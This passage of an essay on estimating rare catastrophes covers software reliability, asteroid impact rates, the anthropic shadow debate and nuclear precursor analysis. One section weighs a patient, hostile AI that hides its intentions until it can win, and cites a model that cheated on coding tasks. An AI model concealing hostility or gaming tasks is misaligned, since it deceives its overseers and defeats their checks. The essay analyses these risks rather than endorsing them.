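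Fixing faults as they appear does not solve this problem, because it removes the most frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs from a program one at a time. They estimated that reaching the required reliability would have meant removing 23 bugs, the last of which would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

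Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two versions will hardly ever fail together. But people tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, failures coincided among 27 versions far more often than independence would predict. If shared failures came once in ten million hours, engineers could test for a century, probably see none, and wrongly conclude that the versions failed independently.

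Regulators rely on evidence about how the software was made. The standard document in the 1990s and 2000s was DO-178B, which lists the plans, reviews and tests that developers must complete. The more dangerous a software failure would be, the more of these are required. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition in every decision can by itself change that decision's result. DO-178C, its successor, gives no guidance on common methods of predicting reliability because they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

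Littlewood and Strigini criticize this approach in *Validation of ultra-high dependability… 20 years on* (2011). They summarize it in terms that some people called a caricature: the authorities demand a very low probability of failure, admit that nobody can prove it, and accept some other, insufficient method instead. They do not doubt that good practices help, but they found little hard evidence of how much. Faster computers have since let engineers simulate far more hours of operation, but the engineers must then worry about whether the simulator is accurate. Littlewood and Strigini would prefer regulators to set a less strict requirement where necessary, at least at first, and to defend it openly as a judgment about acceptable risk.

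Some products are extremely reliable, but people learn this by using many copies for years. Even then, the record can be misleading. American telephone switches had reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Aviation regulators can let a new type of aircraft fly before its record is long enough to show how reliable it is because, even after a terrible crash, the remaining aircraft can be grounded and repaired.

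### Asteroids and the step from small to large

With asteroids, people can learn about large impacts from small ones. Collisions in space break rock into many small pieces for every large one, and over a wide range of sizes the rate of impacts follows roughly a power law:

N(>D) = C × D⁻ᵇ

Here N(>D) is the number of impacts per year by asteroids wider than D, and C and b are constants that astronomers estimate from observation. For asteroids between tens of metres and a kilometre wide, b is roughly 2, so asteroids ten times as wide hit about a hundredth as often. The relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and astronomers can extend that line from impacts they have seen to ones they have not.

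Geologists can check the large end of the line by counting craters. The Moon has no weather to wear craters away, and parts of its surface have been dated from rocks that astronauts brought home, so geologists can convert the counts into impact rates. On Earth, a buried crater about 180 kilometres wide at Chicxulub in Mexico marks the impact that killed most of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago.

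Recent estimates of how often asteroids hit the Earth agree fairly well with old ones. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) describes a simulation in which three of five million objects, on orbits like those of known asteroids, hit the Earth. Combining that rate with an estimated 22,800 real objects wider than about 140 metres gives roughly one impact every 11,000 years. One simulated hit more or fewer would have changed the estimated rate by a third. Still, the result is broadly similar to what the astronomer Ernst Öpik calculated in 1958, when people knew of very few such objects.

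Since then, astronomers have replaced much of the statistics with direct observation. In 1994 they watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave scars in its atmosphere larger than the Earth. According to Astronomy (2025), this alerted Congress to the danger, and in 1998 it ordered NASA to find the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, which are big enough to cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers then knew of about 200, or 20 percent. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) reports that they had since found 874, with an estimated 50 left. The search for smaller ones is less advanced, with 11,373 found above 140 metres and about 14,000 still to be found. ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) lists 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids of all sizes, of which 2,221 have some chance of hitting the Earth, usually a very low one. *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield*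 (2025) estimates that the new Rubin Observatory in Chile will find about 127,000 near-Earth objects in ten years.

Finding an asteroid is much more informative than another year without an impact, because astronomers can then calculate its path decades ahead. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) gives a rate of one impact every 100,000 to 1,000,000 years for asteroids wider than a kilometre. At one every 500,000 years, the chance of an impact in the next century would be 1 in 5,000. If astronomers have found 95 percent of these asteroids and none of those is going to hit, the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000. *Parameter resolution of near-Earth asteroids using LISA* (2026) cites a lower estimate of 88 percent found, which would make the chance about 1 in 42,000. Surveys find bright asteroids on ordinary orbits more easily, so the missing ones are not a random sample.

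Even the evidence on asteroid impacts has gaps. Asteroids about ten metres wide are hard to spot with telescopes and hit too rarely for fireball cameras to record many of them. *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025) reports estimates of their impact rate ranging from once every two or three years to once every 20 to 40 years. The power law gives only the frequency of impacts, so scientists need separate calculations to work out how large an impact would end civilization.

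Extrapolating from small events to large ones works for asteroids because the same process produces harmless and catastrophic impacts, and one measurable quantity, size, connects them. It fails when a large event has a different cause from the small ones, or when the system changes while people are collecting the data. Littlewood and Strigini explain that it usually fails for software too. An engineer can overload a bridge to learn whether it will hold ordinary traffic, but software tends to fail on particular combinations of inputs, and no general measure of stress connects the inputs it handles to the ones that make it fail.

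Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the asteroid method cannot be extended to other existential risks, because it depends on a purely physical system. That goes slightly too far, since geologists can also estimate the frequency of huge volcanic eruptions from the ash they left. But they are right about AI. A hostile takeover would not simply be a very large chatbot error, so there is no good reason to expect it to fit a trend drawn from past AI accidents ranked by damage.

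### Harmless conversations with AI

Barnett and colleagues point out that people rarely if ever catch AI plotting to kill everyone, and they base this on a very large record. They write that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in its training data, often giving it new tools and powers. If a model had a million conversations a day for a year and nobody found such a plot in any of them, the rule of three would put the chance of a detectable plot in a conversation of that kind below about 1 in 120 million.

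This is a strong result about conversations of that kind, but Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about a situation in which an AI could kill everyone without being stopped. No conversation so far has been a trial of that situation, so n is zero and the rule gives no bound. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary programs: engineers cannot infer a program's reliability in one setting from its reliability in another. The nuclear tests that Sagan discussed had the same limitation, since they burned no cities.

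Conversations with the same model are also not fully independent evidence. We can learn a great deal about a model from a million conversations with it, but it is still only one example of the sort of drives that training produces. When a company releases a new model, only some of the evidence from earlier models carries over to it. The record would also omit any plot that nobody noticed.

Barnett and colleagues reply that a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be generous or could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should take the second possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plan. They think the same goes for the idea that friendly AI systems are secretly hostile. The comparison helps them less than it seems to, because people trust the cookies on the basis of a long record in which countless co-workers had the chance to poison their colleagues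 and almost none did. The record for AI doesn't include cases in which systems had a comparable chance to do harm.

Harmless behaviour is some evidence of safety, because some dangerous systems would have revealed themselves by now. Suppose training might produce an AI that is benign, hostile and impulsive, or hostile but patient enough to wait until it can win. The starting probabilities here, and the 10 percent chance that an impulsive AI would have behaved well so far, are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

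| Kind of AI | Probability before | Chance of a harmless record | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 50 percent | 100 percent | 65 percent |
| Hostile and impulsive | 25 percent | 10 percent | 3 percent |
| Hostile and patient | 25 percent | 100 percent | 32 percent |

The total probability of hostility falls from 50 percent to 35, so the sceptic is right to be somewhat reassured. But the probability of a patient, hostile AI rises, because such an AI was just as likely as a benign one to produce the harmless record. More conversations of the same kind could nearly rule out an impulsive AI, but the probability of a patient one would stay at about one in three.

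The argument then depends on how likely a patient, hostile AI was to begin with. Such a system needs a goal that extends beyond the conversation, an understanding that it cannot win yet, and enough self-control never to reveal its hostility while talking with millions of people. Early chatbots almost certainly could not have managed this, so their friendliness was not that kind of deception. The sceptic can fairly count it as evidence about what training produces, though it is weaker evidence about later systems that are more capable and trained differently.

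The record also becomes more informative as people give AI more power. A chatbot that can only write text has little to gain from betraying anyone, but an agent with access to a company's servers or somebody's bank account might be able to steal and get away with it. If such agents stay honest, that is evidence about what AI does when a betrayal could succeed. The evidence on small temptations is mixed so far, since one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples is a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Even a perfect record would not show what AI does when nobody can stop it, because an agent that robs one company can still be stopped by people elsewhere.

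## Whether our own survival is biased evidence

Humanity's long survival may be weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people could never find their own extinction in the historical record. Several philosophers and scientists have argued that the past looks safer than it was because of an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when what people can observe depends on someone being there to observe it.

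### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom named the problem in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). The shadow is the set of past catastrophes that no one could find in their own history, because they would have left no observers. The three researchers show how it might mislead people by reusing a calculation from Ćirković's *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). The calculation concerns eruptions like that of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, which was the most severe of the past two million years.

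Let P be the chance of such an eruption in a given million years, and let Q be the chance that humanity survives one. There are three possible histories:

- No eruption happens, with probability 1 − P.
- An eruption happens and humanity survives it, with probability PQ.
- An eruption happens and kills everyone, with probability P(1 − Q).

Nobody can look back on a fatal eruption. Among the histories that do leave somebody to look back, the proportion containing an eruption is

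PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and his co-authors set P, the chance of an eruption, at 0.5 and Q, the chance that people survive one, at 0.1. Out of 1,000 Earths, 500 would have no eruption and 500 would have one, and people would survive on 50 of those. That leaves 550 Earths with people, of which only 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high. They conclude that people who estimate the danger from the historical record will put it far too low.

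The factor of 5.5 comes from dividing P by the proportion that survivors see, which gives (1 − P + PQ)/Q. This grows without limit as Q approaches zero. For events that would certainly kill everyone (Q = 0), the paper therefore concludes that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". Survivors would find no such event in their past whether the events were rare or common.

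Ćirković and colleagues think some estimates of natural danger avoid this bias. Astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies, and can use the stars near the Sun to estimate how likely one is to pass close enough to pull the Earth out of its orbit. Neither method depends on the Earth having survived. The bias is a problem for estimates that rely mainly on the Earth's own record, most clearly those for supervolcanoes. Ćirković and colleagues also see a possible trace of it in a chart of known craters, where large young ones are missing. This is weak evidence, because large impacts are so rare that any short period would probably contain none.

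### Reading the danger from the age of the Earth

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for a way around the bias when studying events that would destroy or permanently sterilize a planet. They argued that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years does not rule out a universe in which a typical region is sterilized every 10,000 years, because Earth might have been extremely lucky.

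For most such events, researchers could check other objects, whose destruction would not have prevented us from existing. None of the other planets in the solar system has turned into a black hole, and astronomers can see many stars more than ten billion years old. The difficult case is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody could see it happen elsewhere, because the light from the event would arrive at the same moment as the destruction.

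Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation instead. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, when many habitable planets already existed. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would have escaped it for that long, and nearly all observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier. They took an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t, written f(t), and multiplied it by the chance that a region had escaped until then:

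share of observers on planets formed at time t ∝ f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

If catastrophes struck a given place more often than once every 2.5 billion years on average, an observer would have less than a 5 percent chance of living on a planet that formed as late as the Earth. If they struck more often than once every 1.1 billion years, the chance would be below 0.1 percent. These results do not depend on how long intelligent life takes to evolve, because allowing for that time multiplies every planet's chances by the same factor. The calculation implies that these catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years.

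In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005), the physicist Adrian Kent objected to the exponential factor because most catastrophes can destroy a planet only after it has formed. A black hole that passed through the region earlier, for example, would probably have left by then. Suppose one planet formed five billion years after the Big Bang and another after nine billion, and each needs 4.6 billion years to produce observers. If asteroids strike both at the same constant rate, both have the same chance of lasting long enough. The rate then makes no difference to which planet observers are likely to find themselves on, so they cannot work out the rate from when their planet formed.

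Vacuum decay is different because it would also prevent new planets from forming. The later planet's region would have to escape decay for an extra four billion years. If decay came once in a billion years on average, the later planet would be about 55 times less likely to produce observers. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent, among others, for finding loopholes in an earlier draft. They need the formation date only for vacuum decay, and for that hazard their method withstands Kent's main objection. They say the bound does not apply to nuclear war, engineered microbes or other dangers that exist only once somebody has developed the technology.

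### Two hundred thousand years of survival

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how likely humanity is to die out from natural causes in a given year. Adding up the known hazards would miss any that nobody has thought of, so the paper uses how long humanity has survived all natural hazards, known and unknown. Fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, and one from Morocco may be about 315,000. The genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species, goes back about two million years.

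If the annual rate of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving for t years is

e^(−μt)

This is the likelihood function, which gives the probability of humanity's observed survival at each possible annual extinction rate, μ. At a rate of one extinction in 100 million years, humanity would almost certainly last 200,000 years. They calculated the rate at which survival would be ten times less likely than that. This happens when μ × 200,000 is about 2.3, which makes the annual risk about 1 in 87,000. They also used a much stricter standard, under which survival would be a million times less likely.

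| Record of survival | Annual risk that makes it ten times less likely | Annual risk that makes it a million times less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The method is essentially the rule of three with different thresholds, applied to years instead of patients. It assumes that people today face no greater natural risks than their ancestors did.

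They then tried to correct for selection. A species that needs a long time to develop science will find a long past when it first studies its history, whether it faced little danger or was lucky. They called the point at which a species can date its own fossils "observerhood", and modelled several ways of reaching it. It might require a single chance event, perhaps a mutation that made language possible, and that event might become more likely as populations grew. It might instead require several chance events in order, or take a fixed amount of time.

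If observers arise through a single chance event of constant probability, selection hardly affects the bounds. However long that event usually takes, the bound of 1 in 87,000 rises to no more than about 1 in 53,000, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. For example, if human species usually died out within 1,000 years but science usually took a million years to develop, a few lucky species would still develop it. They would typically do so in about 1,000 years, so they would look back on a much shorter record than ours.

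The fixed-time model instead assumes that science always takes exactly 200,000 years to develop. Every species that develops it will then have survived at least that long, so its record of survival contains no information about the danger. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this model as implausible. If human species typically died out within 10,000 years, the odds against one lasting 200,000 would be hundreds of millions to one. Anyone who accepts that much luck should allow at least the same chance that science could develop early. They add that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, while the general change to modern behaviour in Europe and western Asia came about 45,000 years ago. Some communities were therefore more than 100,000 years ahead of others, so the timetable was probably not fixed.

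They also considered evidence that depends less on our own survival. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and typical extinction rates for mammals fall well within the bounds. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million. Toba was a harder case, because by one estimate eruptions of at least a thousand cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years. If they usually killed everyone, humanity would have needed extraordinary luck to survive this long. But people in South Africa thrived before and after Toba, and most of the great apes show no sign of a population collapse at the time. So the chance of surviving such an eruption was probably much higher than the 10 percent in Ćirković and colleagues' example.

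### The case against the shadow

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that it is misleading to compare past extinctions to small fish that slip through a net. In this comparison, someone whose net has six-inch holes catches only fish longer than six inches, and so learns almost nothing about how many small fish are in the pond. Past extinctions seem to escape our notice in the same way.

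Sarah knows that the net has big holes and that she caught only big fish. Given the holes, she learns nothing more about small fish from the catch. But suppose someone who knew the pond had designed the net to catch every fish in it. The big holes would then be good evidence that the pond had no small fish. Sarah could not have caught a small fish in either case, so her inability to get different evidence cannot settle what her evidence shows.

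Thomas thinks that humanity's survival resembles the specially designed net. Once we know that humanity has survived for a long time, learning that no past eruption killed everyone adds nothing. But the survival itself is evidence that such eruptions are rare, because humanity would probably have died out by now if they were common. Similarly, a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns little from finding that none of them had a fatal heart attack before 100. The researcher would learn a great deal if ten people picked at random when they were young all reached 100.

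Thomas starts with a coin example to check whether it matters that the observer's own life was at stake. Jacob flips a coin many times to estimate its bias and gets heads on a fraction f of the flips, so he should conclude that the chance of heads is close to f. His dog, Gemma, sometimes barks when the coin lands heads, but today she stays silent. Silence is more likely if there were few heads, but Jacob has already counted them. If she stays silent after any one head with probability q, she stays silent through k heads with probability qᵏ, whatever the coin's bias. Jacob should therefore ignore her silence, because it adds no evidence about the bias beyond his count.

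Thomas then replaces heads with eruptions and barks with fatal eruptions. Jill lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She studies Earth's geological record and finds eruptions in a fraction f of past periods, none of them fatal. She would have been alive to discover a fatal one, so the shadow does not affect her. Like Jacob, she should conclude that the chance of an eruption is close to f.

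Jack lives on Earth and reads the same record. He and Jill know the same things about both planets, including that both exist. The one important difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no reason why either of them should learn anything about volcanoes from that, so Jack should agree with Jill. Jack might never have existed, but that does not change his evidence. *Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford, 2022) had made a similar argument about a planet where catastrophes sometimes turn the sky permanently green. People who see a blue sky should estimate the danger from the number of past catastrophes and ignore the colour.

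Jack can be right to trust the record even though the calculation behind the factor of 5.5 is correct. That calculation shows what survivors will see when the danger is already known, but Jack has to infer the danger from what he sees. Suppose he finds one eruption in the past 11 million years, and people had a 10 percent chance of surviving any eruption. He wants to know whether the chance of an eruption is 1 in 11 per million years, as the record suggests, or 1 in 2, as he would get by multiplying by 5.5. To compare these possibilities, we can imagine 100,000 planets for each and count the survivors.

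| | Chance of eruption is 1 in 2 | Chance of eruption is 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Planets with survivors after 11 million years | 139 | 39,100 |
| Planets with survivors and exactly one past eruption | 54 | 3,855 |

Among planets with survivors, 39 percent of the dangerous ones have exactly one eruption in their past, compared with 10 percent of the safer ones. If Jack took survival for granted and looked only at the number of eruptions, he would therefore favour the more dangerous possibility by about four to one. This is the selection effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed. But survivors are about 280 times as common on the safer planets, so when Jack includes both facts, the evidence favours the safer possibility by about 70 to one. The evidence from survival cancels the selection effect, and Jack's best estimate is the frequency he observed.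 Thomas calls leaving survival out a form of base-rate neglect, the mistake a doctor makes by looking at a test result and forgetting how common the disease is.

If every eruption is fatal, the same reasoning leads Jack to conclude that eruptions are very rare. An estimate of zero would probably be too low, but not because of the shadow. Someone who sees a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row should likewise think that heads is very unlikely but not impossible.

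Will Howard objected to this in the online discussion of Rose's (2024) post about the paper, also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He imagined a game in which players repeatedly draw a ball from a jar and die if it is red. Everyone who survives has seen only green balls, so, he argued, even players with dangerous jars will think their jars are safe. Howard withdrew the objection after simulating the game. Some survivors are badly misled, but only a few, because most players with dangerous jars have died.

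Crisford gives a starker example with two guns. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, points it at himself, pulls the trigger and survives. Players who keep the same gun for a second round survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive both about once in 1,000, because they have to use the dangerous gun once. Keeping the gun would have no advantage if surviving the first round were not evidence about which gun it was. A commenter named Jonas Moss had argued that survivors should treat their survival as a certainty, since only survivors can do the analysis, but he gave up that argument after considering the bets.

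Thomas applies the same reasoning to the earlier papers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it as given that humanity would reach observerhood, and then asked what its survival up to now added. But humanity had to survive in order to reach observerhood, and that is evidence too. With all of the evidence included, the likelihood is

P(humanity survives until now) × P(science develops by now, given that survival)

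The chance that science develops in the time available does not depend on the extinction rate, so it cancels when rates are compared. The uncorrected bounds therefore hold even if science takes a fixed 200,000 years. Tegmark and Bostrom also took the existence of observers as given. If the 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay here are ordinary evidence, the average time between decays is at least 4.5 billion years by the 5 percent standard. On Thomas's account, there was no bias to correct, and Tegmark and Bostrom's method gave a weaker bound than this simpler one.

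### What the rebuttal assumes

Thomas's argument depends on assumptions about self-locating evidence, which is evidence about who, where or when one is. He needs Jack to treat being Jack and being Jill as equally likely at every possible eruption rate, before considering which of them he is. Otherwise, learning that he was Jack could change his estimate of the rate. Thomas considers this equal weighting a requirement of rationality, though he acknowledges that some Bayesians allow people more freedom to choose their starting probabilities. Even they would have to explain why Jack's choice should differ from Jill's.

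A more contentious assumption concerns chance. Eruptions, unlike Jacob's coin, affect how many people will ever live. Suppose a man with total amnesia knows that he exists but not who he is. He thinks the world is equally likely to contain 10 people or 100, and that Jacob is one of them in either case. He has a 1 in 10 chance of being Jacob in the small world and a 1 in 100 chance in the large one. So if he learns he is Jacob, he should favour the small world by ten to one. If a coin flip had decided the size of the world, his confidence that it landed heads could not match the known chance both before and after he learned who he was.

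Thomas says that in ordinary situations, people who know who they are should match their beliefs to the known chances. He is not much concerned about what the amnesiac should think. His rule seems sensible, since otherwise nobody could estimate the bias of a coin without first considering whether the result might affect the future population. But adopting it is a choice, and philosophers who study self-locating evidence disagree about it.

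Under the self-sampling assumption, the amnesiac should reason as if he were picked at random from all the observers in some group, called the reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, he should treat his own existence as evidence for worlds that contain more observers. Commenting on Rose's post, Trammell tested the shadow under both assumptions. In the simplest version, the world lasts at most two years, with one observer in each year, and the risk of extinction after the first year is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 10. Someone who starts out thinking the two risks equally likely, then finds himself in the second year, should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50 percent to about 36 percent. Both assumptions give this answer, and so does ordinary updating. If the shadow hid all evidence about the risk, the probability would stay at 50 percent.

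Lukas Finnveden replied that the agreement depends on there being only one planet. With two planets, the self-sampling assumption gives 38.5 percent instead of 36, so survival is slightly weaker evidence of safety. Trammell attributed the difference to the doomsday argument, a separate and much-disputed argument that humanity will probably end soon because otherwise we would be surprisingly early among all the people who ever live. Finnveden came to agree and thought the effect would stay small with any ordinary reference class.

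The full shadow returns under unusual conditions. Crisford imagines a very large number of inhabited planets that share the same unknown risk, and a reference class containing only people who live at the same stage of their planet's history as we do. Some planets will reach that stage whatever the risk is, and everyone in the class lives on one of them. Finding oneself on a planet that survived would then be no evidence about the risk. But this reference class is hard to justify or even define, because it has to include aliens. The class might consist of those who live 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, or 100,000 years after their species began to speak. Crisford points out that Bostrom himself, in *Anthropic Bias*, distrusts arguments that work only with a very particular reference class.

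Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, multiply the chance that a particular person exists at all by the chance of being that person among everyone in the reference class. They argue that the choice of class does not affect any substantive conclusion if the class is large enough for the question. If they are right, Crisford's special class looks too small for asking how often planets die, because it leaves out everyone who lived on a planet that died earlier. Their method also lets survival count as evidence, because a person born late in a planet's history is more likely to exist if the planet is safe. In Trammell's two-year example, the method gives the same 36 percent.

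Selection still matters for the question Ćirković began with in 2007, whether the Earth's history is typical of habitable planets. If some planets are much safer than others, most observers will live on the safer ones and should not assume that the rest are equally safe. But this gives no reason to think that the Earth, whose risks people need to estimate, is more dangerous than its record suggests.

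### Old records and new technologies

If Thomas is right, humanity's survival is ordinary evidence, and it shows that natural extinction is unlikely in any given century. The absence of extinction from the record also counts for as much as the absence of a lasting collapse, although only the collapse could have left people to write about it. When sceptics say that humanity has always come through, people who worry about extinction sometimes use the shadow to reply that anyone left to discuss the matter would say the same. That reply is therefore a poor one.

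Even if Thomas's argument is rejected, the anthropic shadow has little effect on estimates of most man-made dangers. It applies only to events that leave nobody alive, and a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. If such a war had a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone, Q would be 0.9, and Ćirković and colleagues' formula would raise an estimate of the risk by at most 11 percent. That correction is far smaller than the uncertainty that remains after 80 years without nuclear war. The shadow would not apply at all to an AI takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless.

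The better replies to the sceptic are that an existential catastrophe would be irreversible and that some of its possible causes are too new to be covered by our long record of survival. In the formula e^(−μt), t must be the time people have been exposed to the hazard, which for superintelligence is still zero. Even at an annual risk of 10 percent, people would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving the first year of exposure.

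The two sides agree on this point. Ćirković and colleagues say it is generally difficult to learn about man-made hazards from deep history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their bounds to risks that have stayed constant or fallen, and say they can offer no similar guarantee about nuclear or biological weapons.

The old record is more useful when technology only makes a natural danger worse. Air travel, for instance, could spread a new disease much further than it would have gone in the Stone Age. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if naturally occurring disease now has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern conditions must have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as it used to be, or at least 870 times using their tightest bound. Anyone who thinks the risk is that high would have to explain what made it increase so much.

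A sceptic could also point out that no past invention has ended humanity. On Thomas's view, this is legitimate evidence, even though a fatal invention would have left no one to count it. But the record is short. If a hundred past inventions were powerful enough to count, the rule of three would still allow a risk as high as 3 percent from the next one. Even that figure assumes the next invention is no more dangerous than the others were.

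## Near misses and accident precursors

A short record without disaster is weak evidence of safety, but it usually contains smaller failures that engineers can learn from. If an accident requires four things to go wrong in a row, each of the four may have happened many times even if the full sequence never has. Engineers call an event a precursor if it completes part of such a sequence but stops short of the accident.

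The nuclear industry has used this method for decades. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so water must keep flowing over the fuel. If the cooling fails for long enough, the fuel overheats and may melt, which engineers call core damage.

### Event trees and the Reactor Safety Study

In the early 1970s no large American power reactor had suffered core damage, and the government wanted to know how likely it was. A team under Norman Rasmussen of MIT estimated the probability in the Reactor Safety Study (1975), usually called WASH-1400. The team drew event trees, which are diagrams that follow an initial fault through each safeguard and assign a probability to every branch. One tree begins with a break in a large cooling pipe. It then branches on whether the plant has electric power, the emergency pumps deliver water, the plant can remove radioactive material from the air inside,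 and the containment building stays sealed.

The team estimated the probability of each branch using fault trees, which work backwards from a failed system to the stuck valves, flat batteries and human mistakes that could have caused it. Valves and batteries fail often enough for people to count the failures.

Here is a much simpler tree with invented figures, for a plant that loses its outside power supply.

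| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The plant loses outside power | 1 in 30 per year |
| The first diesel generator fails to start | 1 in 50 |
| The second generator fails too, given that the first has | 1 in 20 |
| A pump that runs on steam also fails | 1 in 50 |

Multiplying the four figures gives core damage about once in 1.5 million years. The second generator is as well made as the first, but its chance of failure is higher because whatever stopped the first, such as dirty fuel or a careless repair, may also stop the second. Engineers call this common-cause failure. An analyst who forgot about it would use 1 in 50 for both generators and make the accident look two and a half times rarer than it is.

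Rasmussen's team estimated that core damage would happen about once in 20,000 years of operating a reactor. In their summary, they estimated that a hundred reactors were about as unlikely as meteorites to kill a thousand people in a single event.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had "greatly understated" their uncertainty. Data on many components were thin, and nobody had a good way to estimate common-cause failures. Lewis's group still thought event trees were the right method and recommended applying them to precursors as they occurred. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary.

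A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 had already shown how one cause can disable many safeguards. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to insulation, and the fire burned through the cables of several safety systems. Workers saved the reactor by improvising with spare parts and pumps tested less thoroughly than the official safety equipment. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, the NRC calculated in 1982 that another fire disabling that much equipment would have a 39 percent chance of damaging the core.

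In March 1979, two months after the NRC's retreat, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve had closed because of a misleading indicator light. They believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactive material escaped.

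By then, American power reactors had run for a total of more than 400 years. If Rasmussen's figure was right, the chance of core damage in that time was only about 2 percent. If the true rate was once in 1,000 years, the chance was about 33 percent. The accident was therefore about 17 times as probable at the higher rate, which is fairly strong evidence that the study's figure was too low. The accident also gave some support to the study's method. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the danger than the huge pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on, and Three Mile Island was a small leak made worse by human mistakes.

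The accident also had a precursor. In September 1977 a valve of the same kind stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators made the same mistake of cutting back the pumps. But they were running the reactor at only 9 percent of full power, and they noticed the open valve in time. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors wrote a memo warning that the mistake could be serious at higher power, but the company had not passed the warning on to the other plants before the accident.

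### How the NRC scores a precursor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, following a recommendation from the year before (National Academy of Engineering, *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management*, 2004). Plant operators must report malfunctions, and analysts search the reports for events that could have led to severe core damage if more equipment had failed. They then map the failures onto accident sequences in a computer model of the plant and calculate how likely the rest of the sequence was.

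The NRC divides the events into two types. The first is an initiating event, such as a loss of power, that the safeguards must respond to. The analysts calculate its conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage given what went wrong. Suppose that in the invented plant a storm cuts the outside power and the first generator fails, but the second one starts. The analysts treat both failures as certain because they happened. They still give the second generator its usual 1 in 20 chance of failing, even though it started, because they want to know how much the plant was relying on it. Multiplying that by the steam pump's 1 in 50 chance of failing gives a conditional core damage probability of 1 in 1,000.

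The second type is a fault that makes the plant more vulnerable for a while, whether or not anything calls on the broken equipment. For this the analysts calculate the increase in core damage probability over the whole period. If a mechanic discovers that the first generator could not have started at any time in the past six months, the calculation is

½ × 1/30 × 1/20 × 1/50 = 1/60,000

Subtracting the plant's ordinary risk over six months leaves an added risk of about 1 in 61,000. The power may never have failed in that time, so the plant's operating record would have looked perfect.

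The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts an event as a precursor if the estimated probability that it would lead to core damage, or the increase in that probability, is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. For initiating events, it uses a higher minimum at plants where a common kind of shutdown would already exceed 1 in a million. The NRC later lowered its target from no more than one significant precursor a year to zero. In one ten-year review, it counted 138 precursors and dated the last significant one to 2002.

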